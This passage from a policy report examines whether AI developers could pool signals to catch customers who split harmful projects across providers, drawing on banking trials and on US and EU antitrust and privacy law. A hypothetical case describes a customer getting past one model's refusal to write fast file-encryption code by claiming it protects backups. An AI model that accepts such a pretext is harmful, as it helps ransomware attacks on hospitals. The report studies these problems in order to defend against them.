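| Both lists, with looser monitoring | 36 | about 2,500 | 1 in 70 |
| Both lists, with 1,000 researchers who look suspicious everywhere | 9 | about 890 | 1 in 100 |

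Flags on the splitters won't be independent either. If a careless splitter paid both developers with the same stolen card, both would flag the account more often than they would if their flags were independent. A more careful splitter might put the only revealing question to one developer and harmless questions to the other. That person would never appear on both lists, so requiring two flags works worst against the most skilled splitters.

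The calculation also depends on the developers being able to tell when they have the same customer. This is harder with someone hiding a project, who has a strong reason to use different names and email addresses, than with honest people, who mostly use the same ones. If there were only 10 splitters among the million customers, the two lists would have about one splitter in common and still 100 innocent people.

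Developers that pooled the records behind their flags could do better, because they could find patterns that none of them had flagged, like the $12,000 total in the three-bank example. In such cases, pooling could improve both precision and coverage. The best tests of this come from banking.

### Project Aurora

The BIS Innovation Hub develops technology for central banks as part of the Bank for International Settlements. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies that banked with 29 financial institutions in six countries. It then added money-laundering schemes to the data. Some schemes moved money through layers of accounts at different institutions before bringing it back together. Others split cash to stay below reporting thresholds, like the three $4,000 deposits.

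The team ran five detection methods on the same data. One used fixed rules like those banks commonly use, and the other four used machine learning. The team ran each method first on a single institution's payments, then on all the payments in one country, and finally on payments across all six countries.

Fixed rules at a single institution found at most 25% of the launderers. The best result, about 80%, came from a graph neural network with a view across borders. This type of model learns from the connections between accounts as well as from each account's behaviour.

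The BIS Innovation Hub has since advertised the project with a simpler figure. Its web page, *Project Aurora*, mentions detecting potentially "up to 3 times" more money laundering, and a poster for the next phase, *Project Aurora Phase 2*, has "Detected 3x more money laundering" without a comparison. In the full report, the threefold gain is the difference between fixed rules at one institution and machine learning on pooled data from all six countries, with privacy protections added, so it includes the benefits of both pooling and a better model.

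The effects of machine learning and pooling can be roughly separated. On one institution's data, machine learning found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did, so it must have found at least about half of the launderers without pooling. Extending the data to six countries then raised detection to about 80%, at most 1.6 times the single-institution rate. A bank that already used machine learning would therefore gain much less from joining a pool than the headline improvement.

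Pooling did more to reduce false alarms. For every 100 innocent parties that the rules wrongly flagged at single institutions, machine learning on the same data flagged about 60. Pooling data nationally cut that to about 25, and pooling across borders reduced it further for some models.

The gains also depended on the model, and two of the simpler machine-learning methods improved only slightly with more data. The BIS Innovation Hub attributes this mainly to the team's decision not to tune each model separately, and adds that graph neural networks are built to use connections. Pooled records may therefore be of little use to a provider whose software treats each customer in isolation.

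Several features of the test probably made pooling look more effective than it would be in practice. The team chose complex schemes that suited the project's purpose, and pooling naturally helps catch money that moves between institutions. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days. Every institution recorded its payments in the same format with nothing missing. The team also assumed that launderers' habits stayed the same over time, although real launderers change their methods when banks start catching them.

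The Innovation Hub accepts that it needs real-world trials and has made them an aim of the second phase. In July 2025 it was still inviting organisations to submit case studies.

### Project Hertha

A second simulation set a harder standard for banks to beat. *Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, modelled a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million artificial accounts and 308 million transactions. The team divided the customers among eight artificial banks and planted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types.

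Hertha tested a more limited kind of pooling than Aurora. The banks kept their records to themselves, but the payment system that carried transfers between them could send each bank a risk score for its accounts. The system had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and a code for each account, while each bank had far more data on its own customers, including their cash withdrawals and card payments.

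Each party flagged the same proportion of accounts, so none could score better just by flagging more. The table shows the share of illicit accounts that each party found.

| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

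The payment system did worse than the banks, even though it could see transfers between all of them. Detailed knowledge of one customer was slightly more useful than limited knowledge of every customer. Combining both kinds of information raised detection by five percentage points, which meant catching 12% more accounts. The project reports a 26% improvement for new types of scheme, and describes the overall result as "a material, but small improvement".

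Hertha is probably a better guide than Aurora to what competitors would gain from a modest arrangement, because its banks already used machine learning and didn't have to hand over their records. Hertha's scores helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, doubling accuracy for some of them. They helped much less when a scheme used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, which the payment system had no record of.

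A better model again made a large difference. When the team replaced its standard machine-learning model with a deep-learning one, the score for detecting new types of scheme with pooled information rose by 60%, compared with the 26% gain from pooling.

The team also tried several ways of using the payment system's scores. Banks that relied on the scores alone did worse than they would have without them. Banks did best when they fed the scores into their own models and learned from past investigations when to trust them. The payment system can improve only if banks report which of its warnings were correct.

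Models also need confirmed examples to learn from. Models trained on known cases found 39% of illicit accounts using payment-system data. Models that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%, and more than 90% of their flags were wrong. Unusual behaviour is common among honest customers, and adding more customers to the pool doesn't change that.

Even with good examples, the payment system had to trade precision against coverage, as in the two-developer calculation. When it flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were wrong. It could find up to 51% of illicit accounts by flagging many more, but then 73% of the flags were wrong. A provider that closes accounts automatically would need to stay near the first setting, while one that only asks questions could flag more accounts.

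Like Aurora, Hertha used synthetic data. Experts designed its criminal networks, and it left out business accounts. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, has run trials with 13 international banks and over 10 million test transactions. AMLP Forum's *Swift with 13 global banks develop AI-driven, privacy-focused tools* reports that real-time fraud detection doubled in these trials. But test transactions can't show how criminals would respond to a working system.

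### Deployed systems in Singapore and the Netherlands

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched a system for banks to share information about customers in April 2024. The system, COSMIC (Collaborative Sharing of Money Laundering/Terrorism Financing Information & Cases), started with DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. A special law sets out when and how banks may share this information, as summarised in Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*.

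A bank can share information through COSMIC only if the customer shows several warning signs and meets set thresholds. Sharing is voluntary and covers three commercial banking risks: misuse of companies, misuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons proliferation. A bank shouldn't end a customer relationship solely because it receives a warning, according to The Edge Singapore. This rule is close to the safeguard already suggested for AI developers.

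The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, reported COSMIC's first-year results in its *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026). It found that COSMIC had led to 461 additional reports of suspicious transactions worth more than 1.6 billion Singapore dollars (about US$1.2 billion). Banks closed 1,152 accounts and put another 91 customers under closer monitoring. COSMIC led directly to the discovery of two suspicious networks, and further checks by MAS and the banks uncovered several more.

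FATF concluded that the platform had significantly improved the banks' ability to detect "bad actors". The networks are the best evidence for this, since a single bank would have struggled to see them. The other figures are weaker evidence because, like FinCEN's count of reports that mention section 314(b), they measure what banks did, not how many of the customers were guilty.

According to the same evaluation, as Singapore's major banks improved their own analysis, their reports about front and shell companies found with data analytics rose from 236 in 2020 to 2,086 in 2024. That is more than four times the number of extra reports from COSMIC's first year, although COSMIC covered three types of risk. The comparison is rough because the groups of banks may differ and some reports could be in both counts. COSMIC's cases were also large, averaging about 3.5 million Singapore dollars per report.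 But the figures are consistent with the simulations, in which a better model without pooling helped at least as much as pooling did.

Like section 314(b), COSMIC won't find a customer who looks innocent at every bank.

Singapore is now expanding COSMIC. In *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) announced in May that other major banks would join and that banks would be able to share information in significant cases. MAS plans to complete the expansion within two years and cover more types of crime, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS wants to balance wider sharing against "undue de-risking", in which banks drop legitimate customers to avoid trouble. The expansion suggests that MAS and the banks find COSMIC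 useful, but published figures from MAS on how many warnings proved correct would be stronger evidence.

In July 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) to look for patterns across all their payments. Together they handled 9.8 billion transactions a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. TMNL planned to start with companies' payments and eventually include everyone's, according to Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020).

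Unlike COSMIC, TMNL could search ordinary payments for connections before any bank became suspicious. Finding a depositor who gives the teller no reason for suspicion requires that kind of search. Of the systems banks have built, TMNL is probably the closest to what providers would need to catch a well-split project.

But TMNL couldn't learn from the banks' investigations which of its alerts had been right, and Hertha's results suggest this was a serious weakness. Each bank reviewed the alerts on its own and didn't send back the outcome, according to ACAMS's *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead With Joint Transaction Monitoring*. The banks did this to comply with EU privacy law and avoid tipping off suspects.

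In February 2024, a Dutch newspaper reported that TMNL's set-up conflicted with new European rules against money laundering (Mondaq, *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire*). In July, the banks decided to wind TMNL down and look for a model that the new rules would allow (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

Of the real systems, TMNL most resembles the promising simulations, but it provides the least evidence about detection. The banks gave a legal reason for its closure, so the closure is little evidence of whether it caught criminals. Norbert Siegers of TMNL described its impact and lessons that year in *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024). His insider's account is useful on how the system worked, but an independent count of correct alerts would be better evidence of what it achieved.

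### What carries over to AI requests

A bank transfer connects two accounts, and the paying bank, the receiving bank and the payment system between them all record it. Aurora's graph neural network used millions of these connections, so nobody had to guess which accounts had dealt with each other.

AI requests have no common ledger of this kind. If someone asks Claude one question and GPT another, neither developer has a record linking the two conversations. The developers have to infer a connection from a shared identifier, such as a payment card, or from the subject of the questions. They will get some connections wrong and miss many others, so Aurora's 80% figure is a poor forecast for AI. Cash deposits at different banks are a closer comparison than transfers, because nothing in the records connects them either.

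The nearest equivalent to a payment system is an aggregator, which could detect that one customer had sent related questions to three developers' models. It could send each developer a risk score, as Hertha's payment system did, without sharing the questions. Cloud platforms that offer models from several developers could do the same. However, a customer could avoid this by opening an account directly with each developer, or by putting one of the questions to a model on their own computer. The second option resembles the use of cash in Hertha, which weakened detection because the payment system had no record of it.

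Hertha's scores helped most against schemes with many accounts at many banks, which suggests that pooling would most easily catch AI misuse of the same kind, such as a company copying several developers' models through thousands of accounts. Someone who asks three developers a few dozen questions about a weapon looks more like the small schemes that pooling did little to expose. If the comparison holds, pooled detection would protect developers' commercial interests better than it would stop the split projects that worry the public most.

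Confirmed examples are also hard to get. Banks can train a model on years of fraud cases and suspicious activity reports. A developer has records of the accounts it banned, but not of the split projects it missed, which are the ones a pooled system has to learn to recognise. Developers could write artificial examples, as the Hertha team did with its criminal networks, but a model trained on them might learn to find the kinds of splitting its designers had thought of and miss others.

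Research on AI models has made some progress on detecting tasks split across requests to a single developer. In 2025, researchers reported that a monitor that reviews a series of requests together can recognise a split task when checks on each request miss it. This supports the idea that combined records contain a usable signal. But such a monitor receives requests that are already linked and in order, and linking them across several developers is much of the work.

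The other evidence is the US agencies' account of the Chinese companies' distillation. It shows that someone can piece together activity across providers, but it came late and drew on the resources of three agencies. We can't tell from it how many small projects a routine exchange between developers would catch, or how many innocent customers the exchange would flag.

A developer could test whether pooling catches more without sharing any data. It could take old cases in which one customer pursued a harmful project through many requests, and divide each customer's requests at random among three imaginary providers. It would split the requests of a large sample of innocent customers the same way, including researchers in sensitive fields. One detection model would then look for the harmful projects under four conditions: with each provider's share alone, with technical indicators pooled, with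 customer identities pooled, and with the full records pooled. Keeping the model and the number of flags the same would separate the benefit of pooling from the benefit of a better model, which Aurora's headline result did not do.

The results would probably overstate the benefit, because the customers in these old cases didn't expect anyone to connect their requests. People who split a project on purpose would choose more carefully which question to put to which developer. Staff could play that part in a second round, knowing what the imaginary providers share and trying to avoid detection. If pooling indicators still worked nearly as well as pooling full records, developers would have little reason to exchange what their customers wrote. If only the full records worked, developers would have to decide whether the extra detection justified showing customers' conversations to competitors.

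## Does antitrust law forbid AI developers to pool signals?

US antitrust law probably allows AI developers to share most kinds of signal, but the legal risk rises sharply once they agree on what to do about a customer. Neither point is certain, because company lawyers have to reason by analogy from the closest court decisions, which concern industries such as cement and dressmaking.

### Agreements, exchanges and boycotts

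Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. It applies only if there is an agreement. A developer that bans a customer on its own judgement has made no agreement with its competitors, so the ban doesn't break section 1 even if it is unfair.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways, as Felstead explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means a court won't consider the companies' reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all enforce the law, but private parties bring most of the cases,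 and they can win three times their losses.

A good safety reason is of limited help to developers because the rule of reason counts only benefits to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November thinks the decision arguably stops agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Developers therefore have a stronger defence if they can show that their sharing did not harm competition.

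Exchanging information is often legal, but it can help competitors collude. Two developers who know each other's planned prices can keep prices high without signing an agreement. Felstead counts future prices, product plans and data about particular customers as sensitive. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to such exchanges, and they have more cause for suspicion when a market has few sellers.

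The Supreme Court approved something very like pooled detection in *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925). Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a guaranteed maximum price. Some reserved the full amount for the same job from several manufacturers, and took the surplus if the market price rose. The manufacturers compared their contracts to catch these builders, and also exchanged lists of customers who hadn't paid. The Court held that competitors could share such information to protect themselves from fraud. The manufacturers hadn't agreed on how to treat anyone they caught, which helped their case. They were also the victims of the fraud. Developers are victims of distillation, but someone who builds a weapon with a model's help mainly harms other people, so the precedent gives less support for sharing signals about weapons.

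A group boycott is an agreement between competitors not to deal with somebody. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to supply shops that also sold copies of their dresses. It held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was too. The Court has since become less strict, and in 1986 it said that it had generally treated boycotts as automatically illegal only when firms with market power boycott customers or suppliers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. A criminal who uses a chatbot doesn't compete with its developer, so a court would probably judge a joint ban under the rule of reason, which weighs its effects on competition. But a company that distils the developers' models does compete with them, and a joint ban on it looks much more like the designers' boycott.

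### One customer and two developers

Suppose a customer plans to attack a hospital with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The customer asks one developer's model how hospitals back up their records, and asks another developer's model to write a program that encrypts files quickly. The second model refuses at first, but complies when the customer says the program is for protecting backups.

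The second developer could tell the first about this trick. The description contains no information about customers, prices or product plans, and each developer uses it to strengthen its own safeguards. Sharing it does not appear to reduce competition, so the antitrust risk is slight. The risk would grow only if the staff discussed other subjects, for example by mentioning that the flaw would delay a new coding model.

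To find the customer, the developers have to share more information. The first might send the second a code derived from the customer's payment card. The second finds the same card in its records and replies that the customer has asked for encryption software. Each developer then decides for itself what to do. The antitrust risk is higher because they have exchanged information about a particular customer, but it is still modest if they share only what they need to investigate. That includes the request for encryption software but probably not the customer's monthly bill, which would help a competitor work out what discount to offer.

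The developers also have to be careful about what they tell each other afterwards. If both ban the customer on the same afternoon, that doesn't prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a plaintiff must allege more than parallel conduct. But if one developer had written that it would ban the customer as soon as the other did, a jury could infer an agreement from the message. The safest practice is to exchange facts about the customer but not discuss decisions. US banks have more freedom because section 314(b) protects them when they tell each other about closing an account.

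The legal risk rises sharply if the developers agree that both will ban the customer, because each gives up the freedom to decide whom to serve, which section 1 protects. They might well win in court, since excluding one ransomware author hardly reduces competition. But they would first have to defend the case, and after *Professional Engineers* they couldn't count on arguing that the ban protected a hospital. The risk is greater still if the suspicion was wrong, the customer was building a competing product, or all the leading developers joined the ban and left the customer with no comparable model.

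A shared blocklist could be lawful or unlawful depending on its rules. If developers may consult the list and decide for themselves whom to serve, they are only matching customers against it. They have agreed to a boycott if they must refuse everyone on the list, or if every member must ban a customer whom two members have flagged.

### What the government has told companies

Companies had similar antitrust worries about sharing information on hackers, and the Justice Department and the FTC found that lawyers had warned some of them against it. In April 2014 the agencies issued a joint statement saying that "properly designed" sharing of cyber threat information was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and FTC State that Antitrust is Not a Roadblock*, 2014). They reasoned that this information is usually technical and limited in scope, unlike prices,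 output or business plans (Benton Institute, *Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission Issue Antitrust Policy Statement*). Companies still need safeguards to keep commercially sensitive information out of the exchange (Cadwalader, *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement*, 2014), and the statement does not reduce liability under privacy laws (Braverman, *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, 2014).

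How much of this applies to AI is debatable. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the agencies in May that the 2014 statement deals with threat signatures and IP addresses and doesn't adequately cover jailbreaks or poisoned training data. That seems too pessimistic about jailbreaks, which are as technical as any software flaw and reveal as little about business plans. The statement's reasoning fits customer identities and activity records less well, because a customer's prompts are neither technical nor limited and may describe that customer's business plans.

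Congress went further in December 2015 with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Private companies don't violate antitrust law under the Act when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures, or help each other against a threat, for a cybersecurity purpose. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers. Schnabel and Crane, in their August 2026 Just Security article on antitrust and AI security, think the Act is too focused on traditional cybersecurity to cover the new risks.

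Both views can be right about different signals. The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as something that endangers an information system or the data on it. Evidence that a customer is writing ransomware for use against a hospital could plausibly qualify. Questions about how a virus spreads through the air don't qualify, because the danger is to people rather than information systems. The definition also leaves out conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service, which could exclude much of what developers ban customers for.

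The Act was also written to expire after ten years. Congress let it lapse at the end of September 2025, then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. A developer that wants to rely on the Act would first need to check whether Congress has renewed it since.

#### The withdrawn guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC also issued general guidelines in 2000 for companies working with competitors. The agencies withdrew them on 11 December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They said the guidelines were out of date and, in particular, didn't address AI. They confirmed that the 2014 statement on cyber threats still stood.

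The large developers lost less legal protection from this than their complaints might suggest. The guidelines had a "safety zone" for collaborations between companies whose combined market share was no more than 20%, and the leading AI developers would almost certainly have exceeded that. They did lose some reassurance about how the agencies would approach a collaboration. According to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agencies also once had a safe harbour for some information exchanges, which ended under the Biden administration. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, considers most sharing between competitors good for competition.

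Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against withdrawing the guidelines, and Felstead saw this as a sign that the agency might want new ones. American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* explains that the two agencies opened a public inquiry on 23 February 2026 to help them write replacements. Several groups asked them to address AI security. The Mercatus Center published a comment by Alden Abbott, formerly the FTC's general counsel, asking the agencies to presume that genuine joint research on AI is good for competition if it is limited to research, testing and validation. That presumption could cover a trial of pooled detection, but it is less clear that it would cover a permanent system for matching customers.

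The agencies are still wary of information sharing in general, despite the inquiry. In early 2026 they were still signalling enforcement against exchanges of sensitive information, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

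The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). They had issued nothing on AI security when Schnabel and Crane wrote in August. In September a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). In November several of the Chamber's experts were still hoping for guidance.

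### The Schiff–Banks bill

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Senators Schiff and Banks introduced on 23 July 2026, would give developers an exemption in law. Senator Adam Schiff's office has published the text. The exemption covers only the risk that AI could:

- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or otherwise exploited by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
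- substantially help somebody develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security, public health or safety;
- substantially weaken people's ability to oversee it or shut it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms;
- be open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

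This list clearly covers a person who splits a biological weapons project between developers, but not one who uses several models to write messages for a romance scam, because it doesn't include ordinary fraud. Ransomware is less clear. An attack on a hospital may count as a threat to critical infrastructure, but the bill doesn't define "offensive cyber weapon", so lawyers could disagree about ransomware aimed at a chain of shoe shops. US banks were similarly unsure whether section 314(b) covered fraud.

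Split requests are also harder to fit within the bill's protection, because one question about hospital backups doesn't substantially help anybody build a weapon. But the bill protects information "relating to" a covered risk, and defines the risk as a *potential* for harm, so a developer could probably share the question if it had some reason to suspect a larger project. It would have a weaker claim to protection if it shared every question about hospitals in the hope of finding a pattern.

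#### Purpose, use and proof

Developers must share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes if they make up only an insubstantial part of what the developers do. Developers can easily meet this requirement for biological weapons, since they gain little commercially from reporting a would-be terrorist. It is harder to meet for distillation, because stopping it also protects their sales. A defendant in a lawsuit could request internal emails and look for ones about revenue. The wording could therefore make the exemption least secure for distillation, even though the sponsors present distillation as the main reason for the bill.

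Any two "non-Federal entities" can use the exemption, including small developers. It could also cover cloud platforms and aggregators, which may see more of a split project than any one developer does. They can exchange information and "assistance", including software, data and staff. That seems broad enough to cover a jointly run matching system.

A company that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. A developer would probably show a warning to its investigators but not to its sales team. If the recipient breaks this rule, only the recipient appears to lose the exemption, so a developer doesn't have to guarantee its competitor's behaviour before sending a warning.

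The exemption is an "affirmative defence", so a developer that is sued has to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for the purpose the bill allows. This makes the exemption harder to abuse, but it also means the bill would do more to help developers win lawsuits than to keep them out of court. A judge usually can't decide what a developer's purpose was without looking at evidence, which is expensive to collect.

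#### Boycotts and other exclusions

The clause on sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Under the bill, two developers could therefore match their signals about the ransomware author, but they couldn't use this clause to defend an agreement to ban that person. The bill keeps roughly the same limits the courts have set, and reduces the legal risk of sharing within them.

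A second clause may offer another route. It lets companies agree to delay or limit the "use" of AI to reduce a covered risk, if they first give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the planned restriction. The exclusion of boycotts refers only to the information-sharing clause, so a lawyer could argue that a joint ban is allowed after notice because it limits one customer's use of AI. Relying on this reading would be risky, because the sponsors probably had restrictions on models in mind, and the one-page summary from Schiff's office lists boycotts among the things that remain illegal. A developer would also have to send a notice before each joint ban, and the bill would keep those notices secret from the public, including the customer.

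The bill could also indirectly cover distillation by an American company. Its definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying meant to copy a model, whoever does it. If developers could show that a start-up's copying created a substantial risk of, for example, help with biological weapons, they could share information about the start-up under the last item on the list. Domestic competitors are therefore less protected than the bill's focus on four foreign countries suggests, though the ban on boycotts still applies.

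Even with the exemption, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their good faith and purpose, or if the Attorney General showed that their actions were likely to increase security risks overall. For example, a court could shut down a shared collection of jailbreaks that kept leaking to criminals, even if everyone involved meant well.

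| What the developers do | Antitrust protection under the bill |
|---|---|
| Share a jailbreak that helps people build cyber weapons | Yes |
| Match a customer suspected of a biological weapons project, then decide separately | Yes, if they can prove good faith and exclusive purpose |
| Match a customer suspected of ordinary fraud | No |
| Agree that both will ban a suspected weapons builder | Not under the information-sharing clause |
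| Compare accounts linked to a Chinese company's distillation | Probably, unless commercial motives play a substantial part |
| Compare accounts linked to an American start-up's distillation | Only if the copying creates a substantial risk of another covered harm |

The bill removes only antitrust liability. A customer could still sue over a breach of privacy, a broken contract or damage to their reputation. Section 314(b) protects banks against all of these claims, and the 2015 Act also gives companies that share information about cyber threats some protection beyond antitrust. The bill would need substantial additions to give AI developers the same protection as banks.

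#### Progress in Congress

Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version on the same day, with seven cosponsors from both parties, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). Google is the only one of the six Frontier Model Forum (FMF) members listed as an endorser. Other endorsers include AI safety groups, software trade associations and a security-sharing body for the health sector.

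Congress had enacted no antitrust exemption for AI developers by mid-September, as plaintiffs suing several of them pointed out. Attitudes toward an exemption then became less favorable when companies asked for a much broader one that would let them slow development together. Hanley and Rao call that request a ruse. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

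### Does legal fear explain the silence?

Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that fear of antitrust law is now a central factor deterring developers from working together on security. A researcher who finds a flaw may want to call a counterpart at another company that day. Company lawyers can't give general permission for such calls, because their legality depends on the facts of each exchange. A busy researcher facing a long review may decide not to call.

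Schnabel and Crane also find the existing remedies too slow or too formal. A company can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion or the Justice Department for a "business review" of a plan, but the answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to actual losses. But the Act is designed for ventures under a contract. New guidance from the agencies would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or block claims under state law.

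Private plaintiffs have become a more visible threat since that article appeared. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four consumers sued all four companies six days later, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

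*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on press reports and the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said that his company wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs treat these remarks as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. A cautious lawyer could conclude that even asking in public whether something is legal carries a risk. But the suit is about slowing down products, which resembles a restriction of output and so comes close to conduct that is illegal in itself. It gives little indication of how a claim over shared jailbreaks or matched accounts would fare.

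Other lawyers think antitrust law already gives developers enough room to cooperate on safety. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E argues that AI companies can do more collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Felstead isn't convinced that genuine safety collaboration would break the law, and expects most of it to survive under the rule of reason. Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce experts thought existing law was already enough to distinguish honest cooperation from collusion, even in coordinated slowdowns, which are legally harder to defend than sharing signals. If they are right, existing law should also be adequate for shared warnings about jailbreaks.

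The existing remedies also suit pooled detection better than a researcher's urgent phone call. FMF members have already signed an agreement, so the 1993 Act's contract requirement is no great obstacle, at least for a research trial of pooling. A wait of several months for a business review would be tolerable for a matching system meant to run for years. As a precedent, in 2000 the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats.

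The two camps agree more on the law than on how to respond to it. Schnabel and Crane accept that some sharing is presumably legal today, and that the 2015 Act may have clarified the limits of antitrust law without changing them much. Felstead agrees that uncertainty can deter lawful cooperation. The two camps still disagree about how many useful exchanges the law deters, and whether guidance would be enough to make those exchanges happen.

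Much of the evidence on this question comes from people with an interest in the answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for government action and suggested that antitrust law hinders them. Chris Meserole testified that FMF members had been cautious about distillation for this reason, and he runs an organisation that those companies fund and govern. Schnabel is president of the Law Reform Institute, which developed its own legislative proposal in 2025 and advised the bill's sponsors, as the article discloses. They may well be right, since few outsiders know what a company's lawyers have blocked. But a company that would rather not help its competitors could also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse, and Schnabel and Crane themselves mention commercial pressure and personal rivalries as other causes.

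The cybersecurity precedent doesn't settle the matter either. Schnabel and Crane point out that Congress still felt a need to legislate after the 2014 statement, which suggests that the guidance left companies uncertain. But the 2015 Act dealt with much more than antitrust, including sharing with the government and protection from other lawsuits, so Congress had other reasons to pass it.

FMF members' record of sharing without an exemption is a better guide. They have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but by June 2026 they hadn't discussed how to counter distillation. Fear of antitrust law would produce this pattern, because the legal risk is low for sharing techniques and much higher for joint action against a competitor. Self-interest could explain part of it, since sharing a jailbreak does a developer little harm. But it doesn't explain as well why they hadn't discussed distillation,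 because they would gain financially from cooperating against it. This gap is probably the strongest evidence that the law deters some cooperation. It is weaker evidence that the law deters developers from sharing signals about ransomware authors and would-be terrorists, who aren't competitors and whom they have less financial reason to pursue.

The FMF could improve the evidence by reporting, without naming companies, how many exchanges members proposed, how many were stopped by lawyers, and why. The case for the bill would be much stronger if antitrust law was the reason for most of the rejections. If lawyers mostly worried about privacy, the exemption would leave the main obstacle in place.

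### European competition law

A US exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and looser "concerted practices" that restrict competition by their nature or in their effects. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it brings benefits, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

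The EU's top court considered a system similar to customer matching in *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), when Spanish banks wanted to share a register of borrowers' credit histories. The court held that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't see which other lender supplied the information, and every lender can join on equal terms. AI developers could design a matching system that hides the source of a warning and is open to start-ups. The condition on market concentration would be harder to meet, because only a handful of companies make the leading models.

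## Can customers' data be compared without exposing it?

Two providers can find out which suspicious customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Cryptographers developed methods for this decades ago, and they work well for exact details such as email addresses. Comparing what customers wrote to a chatbot is much harder. In the United States, a developer that showed a customer's prompts to a competitor might break privacy law, even if antitrust law allowed the exchange.

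### What US law lets AI developers disclose

The main federal law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to companies that let users send and receive electronic messages, and to companies that store or process data for the public. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* describes the law as broadly barring these companies from voluntarily disclosing customers' communications to the government or anyone else, with some exceptions.

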